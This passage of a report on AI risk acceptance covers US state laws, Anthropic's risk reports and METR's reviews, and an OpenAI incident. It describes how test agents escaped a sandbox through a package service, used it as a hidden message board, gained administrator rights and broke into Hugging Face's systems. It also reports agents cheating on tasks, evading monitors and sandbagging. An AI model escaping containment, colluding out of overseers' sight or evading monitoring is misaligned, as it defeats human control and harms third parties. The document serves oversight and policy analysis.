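If the agent used a recruiter's login instead, one successful attack could expose all 2,000 applications that arrive in a month, not just the attacker's own. Least privilege does much less to prevent an email that promises an unapproved salary. Controlling that risk still requires the fixed templates and recruiter approval already in the register.

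### California's SB 53

The federal rules for agencies don't bind a private company that develops a model for its own customers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most computationally intensive models. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), the law places its heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. A small firm that builds a recruitment agent on another company's model has no duties under SB 53.

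A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must review the framework at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the model's intended uses, the results of the risk assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). The developer can put this information in a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

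Developers need a new report only when they change the model, so they could argue that connecting an existing model to a payment service doesn't require one. The EU code, by contrast, expressly covers new tools.

A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The bill originally required public disclosure, but lawmakers made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Confidentiality is partly justified because an assessment might describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But a developer may run an agent on its own code and servers for months before customers get it, and outsiders would have no right to see the assessment of that period.

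Lawmakers also weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and by exempting false statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. The exemption gives developers a reason to keep records of the evidence they had when they published a risk estimate. If the estimate turns out to be far too low, those records will help show that it was reasonable.

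An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual independent audits from 2030 to check whether developers had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which compares versions of the bill, shows that lawmakers removed this requirement. Such an audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but it is easy to pass if those rules are lax.

### New York, Illinois and the federal accord

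New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the business news outlet The Paypers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A developer covered by both laws will probably follow New York's deadline, which leaves little time to find out why an agent did something, so its first report may have to describe the harm without explaining the cause. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

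Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The federal government may get auditors into the companies sooner through a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January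 2027.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may have to revise the first contracts almost immediately. A company could also choose an auditor whose approach it likes and then press for standards that match. But an auditor who starts in January 2027 can examine a year of decisions before Illinois requires an audit, and may find out which records the companies never kept.

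SB 53 gives the public more information than the federal sign-off does, but a California transparency report can include the results of a risk assessment without naming who decided they were good enough. A federal impact assessment is signed by the person who made that decision, but the public may never see the assessment.

### The summary and the strange email

Dykstra warns that an executive may accept a risk based on a summary, while an operator later encounters the same risk as an ambiguous event.

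Suppose the chief information officer signs a page that rates the risk of a leak as "low, under 1.5 a year". Four months later, a recruiter notices that the agent has sent an applicant an email containing three other people's names, which might belong to the interview panel or to other applicants. The recruiter doesn't know about the accepted risk, so can't tell whether this email is an example of it, and isn't sure who is allowed to switch the agent off. The agent may send 50 more emails before somebody finds out.

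The officer, however diligent, may have had little choice but to read a summary. An official responsible for 150 systems, each with a 200-page package, would need 1,000 hours a year to read every package once at two minutes a page.

Dykstra's remedy is to link the acceptance to the evidence, the assumptions behind it, the people responsible, and the ways to intervene. The official can then see which unknowns the agency is accepting, the recruiter can see how to recognise a problem and stop the agent, and an auditor can trace each claim to a test. For the leak, the entry might tell recruiters to suspend the agent if an email names anyone except the applicant and the interview panel. It would also state the assumption that sessions stay separate, so an engineer who wants to merge them for speed knows this would undo the acceptance.

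The remedy also includes a register of residual unknowns, which lists what nobody has tested, verified or explained. An entry for the recruitment agent might be "not tested against instructions hidden in photographs". It would have an owner, an expiry date and a consequence, such as sending CVs with photographs to a recruiter until the tests are finished. An ordinary risk register tends to omit such unknowns because nobody can assign them a likelihood.

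Dykstra proposes checking whether the connections work. Auditors could change one of the agent's permissions and time how long the agency takes to notice that the old acceptance no longer applies. If that took three months and 20 hostile CVs arrived each month, about 60 would have reached an agent that nobody had tested with the changed permission. This seems the most useful part of the proposal, because an agency could try it on an existing system next week. The framework as a whole is untested, and Dykstra acknowledges that its measures are hard to put into practice and that any list of unknowns will be incomplete.

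### The case for one accountable person

Even if all this linking works, Dykstra holds that some person or role at the agency must be responsible for accepting the uncertainty that remains, though nobody has to understand the whole system. Otherwise, the developer can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the customer's settings, and the customer can blame the recruiter who clicked "approve".

The best argument for a single signatory is that it gives one person a reason to examine the evidence before deciding. NIST reasons that because only the authorising official can accept the risk, that official must review the assessment reports and decide what needs fixing first. In a committee of eight, each member can approve the same package assuming that another has read it. Someone who signs alone knows that an investigator would question them, so they have a reason to ask why both controls missed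 the same 20 CVs.

The same pressure can lead to bad decisions, because an official who expects blame may refuse useful systems or prefer a vague summary that leaves room to claim ignorance later. Dykstra also uses the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs an organisation's responsibility without the means to govern the system. The example is a security operator who has an approve button, a generated summary and no time, but a junior official could end up in the same position. OMB's preference for the lowest appropriate level makes this more likely if agencies treat it as permission to assign the sign-off to whoever is least able to refuse.

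Having the head of recruitment accept the risk also has an advantage, because they are much closer to the strange email than a chief information officer is and will probably recognise it sooner. The value of their signature then depends on whether they can delay the launch, pay for more tests and withdraw the acceptance later. For the recruitment agent, it would make sense for the head of recruitment to accept the risk of unfair rankings and the chief information officer to accept the risk of leaks, with either able to stop the agent without the other's consent.

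## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's outside assessment

Under OMB's memorandum, an official can accept a risk by signing, without giving reasons. By contrast, the risk reports from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, consist almost entirely of reasons. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers agents that work inside the company as well as models it sells. METR, which tests AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports, recently with much more access to the underlying evidence.

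### Risk as an argument

A reader can check one row of a risk register without reading the others. A structured argument starts from a conclusion, such as "the risk of a leak is low", and breaks it into claims that would together establish it. Engineers call a complete document of this kind a safety case.

For the recruitment agent, the register recorded only "No leaks in 500 attacks". The argument against a leak needs at least three claims: that a session can't open a second application, that the testers' 500 attacks resemble what applicants will try, and that nobody will merge the sessions later for speed. An engineer can check the claim about sessions by reading the code, but the claim about attacks is a judgement, and the claim about merging is in effect a promise by management.

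This form of argument suits a developer when the worst outcomes it foresees have never happened. No test measures how often per month AI systems sabotage safety research, so the developer has to argue from what it can measure. The drawback is that people write arguments to persuade, and someone who already wants to release a model can usually think of another reason for releasing it.

### The policy behind the reports

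Anthropic publishes risk reports under a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and is the fifth version since February. It covers four risks:

- people with basic technical training making chemical or biological weapons of known kinds
- well-resourced teams developing new weapons of this sort
- misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions or basic ethics, in high-stakes settings
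- AI that automates research and development, especially research on AI itself.

For each risk, the policy sets out a capability threshold, the company's own plans, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Before February, Anthropic had promised to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

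According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new policy replaces the old promise with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals aren't hard commitments, but missing one would "reflect poorly" on Anthropic.

Anthropic states its acceptance decision in one sentence in the summary of the February edition, its *Risk Report* (2026). The company judges the risks to be low and believes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because it keeps Anthropic in a position to do beneficial things. For each risk, Anthropic assesses both the marginal level (what its own systems add to the risk from other developers) and the absolute level (what the risk would be if every developer behaved as it does). If five companies sold equally dangerous models, each could truthfully describe its marginal risk as small. Assessing the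 absolute level as well makes it harder for a company to excuse its own risk by pointing to competitors. Anthropic still weighs the benefits of its own existence, however, much as the provider of the recruitment agent decided for itself how much a lost interview mattered.

The policy change drew strong criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new version is built around flexibility. Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't show that risks are under control. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied to Calvin in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends the changes as necessary flexibility and argues that a company can raise the industry's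 standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier.

Amodei's reply explains why a company would want this freedom, but it doesn't replace what the old promise gave outsiders, a rule fixed in advance that they could show the company had broken. Under the new policy, they mostly have to show that a 186-page argument isn't good enough.

### What the August report covers

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026), the main case here, on 14 August. It covers models that existed on 15 July, whether or not the company had released them. The misalignment chapter focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic intends to use only internally.

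Without the report, outsiders would have known nothing about Model 2. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the document, that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Internal agents matter a great deal for this kind of risk, as Anthropic reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In California, developers' summaries of risk from internal use go to a state office in confidence, so this part of the report gives the public information that state law does not provide.

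The risk assessment came out a month after its cut-off date for evidence. Mowshowitz remarks that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the cut-off, so the assessment people read in August already left out a current model.

The report has no chapter on cyber-attacks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading, finds no cyber rating or threshold either, even though cyber incidents drive much of the report. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyber-attacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks that Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. That seems right. (The EU code of practice makes cyber offence compulsory in a signatory's model report, so Anthropic has to assess it somewhere, but the public may see only a summary.)

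### Eight claims about misalignment

The misalignment chapter covers an AI that uses powerful access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight pathways. An agent could deliberately do poor safety research, either in general or on chosen projects. It could plant code or training data that helps a future misaligned model. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

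Anthropic then defines the total risk as a sum of expected harms:

total = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + pathways nobody listed + misalignment that somebody engineered.

Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in particular ones. Each of the three natural kinds is in turn a product:

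probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Nobody can fill in the numbers, but this accounting shows which claims must be true for the total to be low. Anthropic's eight claims rest on very different types of evidence, though Anthropic doesn't sort them that way.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Measurement: tests of whether models can reason or act without leaving signs |
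| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehaviour, and a judgement that it isn't catastrophic |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A mixture: earlier models, training experiments and alignment tests |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly judgement, with weaker versions of the evidence for Claim 3 |
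| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A mixture: tests of monitoring, and assumptions about how a model would behave |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Judgement |
| 7 | The eight pathways are sufficient | Judgement |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about how hard it is and who would want to do it |

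Claim 1 matters most, because Anthropic often treats the absence of warning signs as evidence that nothing is wrong, and that works only if a misaligned model would show signs. Suppose that someone starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is pervasively misaligned, and that a well-behaved model never raises a false alarm. (These figures are invented.) If a misaligned model would give itself away 90% of the time, a clean record lowers the suspicion to

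0.05 × 0.1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If it had only a 20% chance of triggering an alarm, the same six months without one would lower the suspicion only to about 4%, and the record alone doesn't show which case applies.

Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also lists the possibilities that models change suddenly as they grow and that they recognise tests more often than it thinks. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but has doubts about the evidence, since a model that could hide its abilities might also hide them during the tests.

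The known misbehaviour in Claim 2 is mostly models breaking rules to finish a task. Anthropic's judgement that this isn't catastrophic seems reasonable for the cases it had examined, but it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported while testing Mythos 5. Deliberately half-hearted work is also hard to detect, so a low count of known cases is weak evidence of how common it is.

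In support of Claim 3, Anthropic points out that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe misalignment after months of heavy use. Its researchers have also deliberately made misaligned models, which misbehaved in obvious ways. The second finding is useful evidence, though the researchers were trying to produce misbehaviour they could study.

The argument about reversible harm in Claim 5 has four steps. A model that wanted to cause such harm would probably have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where the company monitors, the company would notice at least one, and it would then act. Suppose that monitoring covers half of an agent's work and catches 80% of the attempts it covers, so that any one attempt has a 40% chance of detection. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. But if the agent could tell which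 half was monitored and acted only in the other half, the chance would be zero however often it tried, so Claim 5 also depends on Claim 1.

The arithmetic doesn't help with harm that needs only one success, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably catch and contain this. Mowshowitz finds that argument unconvincing and also rejects Claim 6, on the grounds that nobody would have taken measures against pervasive misalignment that nobody had detected. Anthropic says only "somewhat likely" for Claim 6, and its case depends much more on the misalignment not existing.

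Claim 7 has a different weakness. Anthropic knew the eight pathways when it designed its safeguards, so showing that the safeguards handle them is a limited test. Mowshowitz would give the result more weight if the pathways had surprised the people who built the safeguards. A company could run such a test fairly cheaply by having an outside team write five new scenarios each year and checking the existing safeguards against them.

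### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated this risk very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 rating was nearly the same, "very low but not negligible".

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers and published a separate risk assessment for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-behaved model the company had released, but it was also far more capable and worked more independently. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged them harmless at that level of capability but admitted that the same rigour would be insufficient for stronger models.

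The summary of a system card then mistakenly gave the rating as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the August report raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic said it made the change because it was more uncertain, not because it had found its models to be more dangerous. It held that its claims could still support "very low". Its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems.

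Raising a rating because of doubt is good practice. A finance director should treat an estimate of anywhere from 2 to 15 thefts a year differently from a reliable estimate of 6. But the incidents also bear directly on Claim 5. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed that its models had internet access in about 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The company's first search missed a case, which it found while gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A much wider search, of 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring about past incidents, but it gives less assurance that the company would notice the next one quickly.

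Mowshowitz also points out that these claims could never have supported a total risk of "very low", with or without the incidents. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total can't be lower than one of its parts.

Because the ratings are words, the move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold. A rough range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", would let readers compare one report with the next and give reviewers a specific estimate to dispute, without the false precision of an exact probability.

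### Eleven months without the filters

In the August report, Anthropic also admits that its biological weapons filters did not cover some chats, which probably matters more than the new rating. These automatic filters are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 they didn't run on contractors' chats with the models, 133 million in all.

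The February report came out in the middle of this period. It listed the filters among the protections on the most capable models, described how the company tested them, and rated the risk of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company may have written all of this sincerely, on the false assumption that the filters were switched on everywhere. ai.rud.is describes the August change to this rating as a quiet retroactive downgrade.

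Testing how well a control works doesn't show where it is missing. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests but runs on only 95% of conversations, about 6% of dangerous requests get through, six times what the tests suggest. The evidence field for any automatic control in a risk register should therefore record both how often the control works and what proportion of traffic passes through it. Sending harmless test messages through every route into the system can measure the second.

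Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind, partly because the company disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to. These included training that put pressure on models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Redactions, reviewers and approval

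Anthropic removes some text from the public versions. In the April assessment, it says it removes text that would help people misuse models or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The internal Stress-Testing Team, other technical staff and some outside reviewers see the full version, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a sensible check, though it can't help a reader judge what is missing. In the February edition, one appendix is blank except for its heading.

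The August misalignment chapter includes a review written by Claude. One of its concerns, which Mowshowitz shares, is that training may have taught models to do well on the company's alignment tests without making them any better aligned. Any praise in the review should carry almost no weight, because a model that was good at concealment would presumably write a reassuring review. Its criticisms are still useful, since a person can check the reasoning behind them.

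The decision to accept the risk is less visible than the argument for it. The February summary presents the decision as something "we believe" and names no individual. A named executive would be easier to question later, for the same reasons that apply to a federal authorising official.

Once Anthropic determines that its models have reached the threshold for automated research, the policy requires at least one expert and disinterested outside party to review its risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can also request an outside review. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway.

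Models reach this demanding threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, they would make it 81 (9 × 9) times as effective at the doubled speed. Doubling each researcher's output would probably not be enough to double the speed of progress.

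### METR's assessment of four companies

In a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also examined risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Its main concern was a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the developer's knowledge or control.

METR asked whether agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to start one, much as a detective would. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives the main figures:

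| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Means | Agents could complete tasks that take a person more than two days, and scored about 72% on a test of evading controls, compared with about 90% for human experts |
| Motive | 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour; cheating in 16% of the successes on hard tasks |
| Opportunity | Monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in staged scenarios, so they missed some |

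METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one very robust. In the same weeks, Anthropic rated its own sabotage risk as very low. The two findings are compatible because an agent running unnoticed for an afternoon is far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, a reader who saw only Anthropic's rating might not realize that a small rogue deployment was already plausible.

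"Motive" is the most debatable of the three. In its April assessment, Anthropic distinguishes between breaking rules to succeed at a hard task and wanting to escape supervision. The distinction is fair, but a model that gets round restrictions to finish a task could start an unauthorised process for the same reason.

METR's three questions are also much easier to reuse than Anthropic's eight claims. A team responsible for the recruitment agent could work out in a morning whether the agent can email applicants' details to an outsider, whether it has ever broken a rule to complete a task, and whether anyone would notice. However, METR excluded indirect ways AI could undermine human control, which may well include deliberately poor safety research. A month is also a short time in which to observe rare events.

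### Agreeing with the rating but not the evidence

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February chapter on automated research, which rated the risk as very low. METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

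Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. An entry in a risk register can also be right by luck, and a reviewer who checks only whether the rating looks plausible will let bad methods through until they give a wrong answer.

METR reviewed the August misalignment chapter in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Mowshowitz's summary is that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

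METR reviewed the August chapter on automated research in November, this time with extensive non-public data. By then, Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR supports "low" for the models of 15 July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared nearly four months after that date, so much of the time an early warning is supposed to provide had passed before outsiders could confirm that the threshold might have been crossed.

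### How much an assessor needs to see

The better access in November came from a new arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong and who are independent, which rules out holding shares in the company.

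METR had set out its own approach a day earlier. Under its transparency terms, a company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company has done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large test of these terms, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

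Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would spread the risk being assessed. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access would help, because agreement between two teams that had interpreted the evidence separately would be stronger support than one team's judgement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

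Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI developers and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take back any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

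Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banks makes the current arrangement look better than it is. The claim that METR makes no meaningful difference is less convincing, because its involvement has done roughly what an audit should do. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and preparing files for METR led Anthropic to discover a break-in it had missed. Illinois's compulsory audits, due in 2028, should partly fix the problem of authority, because a developer that dislikes an auditor's findings will still have to undergo an audit the following year.

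## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: early warnings and the decision to continue

An incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look for escapes in its own tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour since late May. Responders investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. After a more serious incident on 5 July, the company restarted its cyber tests within two days. With each decision to proceed, OpenAI in effect accepted a residual risk. It hasn't published its internal risk register, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone documented that risk.

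### What the controls were meant to stop

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public models from doing such work, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. Containing the agents therefore depended largely on the sandbox, the isolated environment in which they worked. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents sometimes need to install software, so they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could connect to the internet.

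OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists the risks these restrictions were meant to address: uncontrolled outbound connections, access to forbidden destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. The company says it balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. Although OpenAI doesn't use the term, this describes risk acceptance, since someone judged a route through one shared service narrow enough to leave open.

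### Late May: a team sees the behaviour

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service, at first because they couldn't complete their tasks as set. In the first note, an agent asked for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

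OpenAI doesn't say whom that team told or what anyone decided. The package service stayed in use until 5 July, so for about forty days the company carried the risk that agents would pool what they learned and use it to escape.

Training increased that risk. The model that later led the break-in was in training while the message board existed, and OpenAI found afterwards that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of its training runs. The model was therefore changing while the decision was delayed, whereas a company that puts off a decision about an invoice agent will usually have much the same agent a month later.

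### 27 June: the run continues

On 27 June, a security tool flagged that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The people who decided to continue probably didn't know the most serious fact, that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before. OpenAI reports evidence of this only from the 5 July investigation. The alert also had an innocent explanation, since scanning a network is roughly what an agent should do in a hacking test. The message board was harder to explain as normal behavior, because OpenAI meant agents on separate tasks to stay isolated from one another.

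Someone in that position can have good reason to stop even if they think a disaster is unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a day's pause would have cost $100,000 and prevented any break-in, and that a break-in would have cost $10 million. The pause would have been worth the money if the chance of a break-in was above 1%, since 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000. An engineer who was 95% sure that there would be no break-in would therefore still have had good reason to stop the run.

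### 5 to 7 July: the restart

The agents' activity overloaded the package service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident after finding signs that somebody had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, removed the shared login the agents had used, blocked the known route to administrator rights and rebuilt the service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

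According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board or what the communication between agents meant. But one team had seen the board in May, and responders found it again on 27 June. OpenAI's summary of the case, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. OpenAI doesn't name whoever approved the restart.

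The repairs reset the package service but did not change the model, whose agents had learned during training that they could use the service to pass messages and reach outside systems. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website. By late afternoon, agents had set up a new message board.

OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, after the rebuild. These failures were weak evidence that the repairs had worked, because with no successes in three attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

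The number of agents also increased the risk. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. A message board would then let the others use whatever the first one found.

The entry below is a reconstruction of what a written acceptance of the restart might have looked like, using only what some OpenAI staff knew by 7 July.

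| Field | Possible entry for the restart |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Agents that are good at finding software flaws can reach a shared service that connects to the internet |
| Already seen | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access in May; messages again on 27 June; a takeover of the service by 5 July |
| Controls | Shared login removed, known routes blocked, service rebuilt |
| Evidence needed | The same models try to get out of the rebuilt service under close watch, and fail |
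| Residual risk | Agents find another flaw in the service and attack outside systems |
| Acceptance | A named executive, for one week |
| Review trigger | Any message between agents on separate tasks, or any outside connection |

Under that trigger, the acceptance would have lapsed on the first day if someone was watching for outside connections. The "already seen" row would probably have helped even more, because filling it in means asking other teams what they have noticed.

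### 8 to 21 July: nobody was deciding

OpenAI's account includes no further decision to accept risk over the next eleven days. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July, describing the intruder as an AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

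An alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network led to the discovery. Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they weren't running on these tests. The tests' purpose doesn't explain why, because a monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't distort a measurement of hacking ability the way a filter that blocks hacking would.

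### Known to whom?

Uncontrolled internet access was a foreseeable risk from the beginning, because OpenAI had built restrictions against it. It was a known risk from late May, because staff had seen it happen by then.

It is less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen cooperation between agents on separate tasks. OpenAI calls it unexpected, and it may well have been, but the company was training some models to collaborate through an approved tool and now believes the behavior spread from that training. One team knew about the cooperation after late May, and the on-call responders also knew after 27 June.

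By 7 July, a second flaw in the package service was foreseeable, although nobody could have named in advance the particular flaws the agents would find there. The agents were taking a test of their ability to find flaws, the package service was one of the few pieces of software they could reach, and they had already taken it over once.

Impossible tasks were another foreseeable source of trouble. ExploitGym had already noted that some of its tasks might have no solution, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Deleting them all would be a poor fix, because testers can tell that a new model is more capable when it solves a task that no earlier model could. Letting agents report a task as broken and stop would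 preserve that measurement and remove much of the pressure to cheat.

OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The summary's wording is more useful because OpenAI concedes there that the information it had justified a different decision. That wording also fits the sequence of events, since by 7 July OpenAI's staff collectively had most of the information they needed, but it was spread across at least three groups of people. With a risk register, the person approving a restart in July can see what was observed in May, though this may not make them more cautious.

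### Triggers that would have reopened the decision

Warnings look obvious in hindsight. To help correct for this, this section uses only triggers that had been set out before the break-in. They come from the US military's safety standard, Singapore's guidance for agents and the EU code of practice.

| Trigger | What met it | Date |
|---|---|---|
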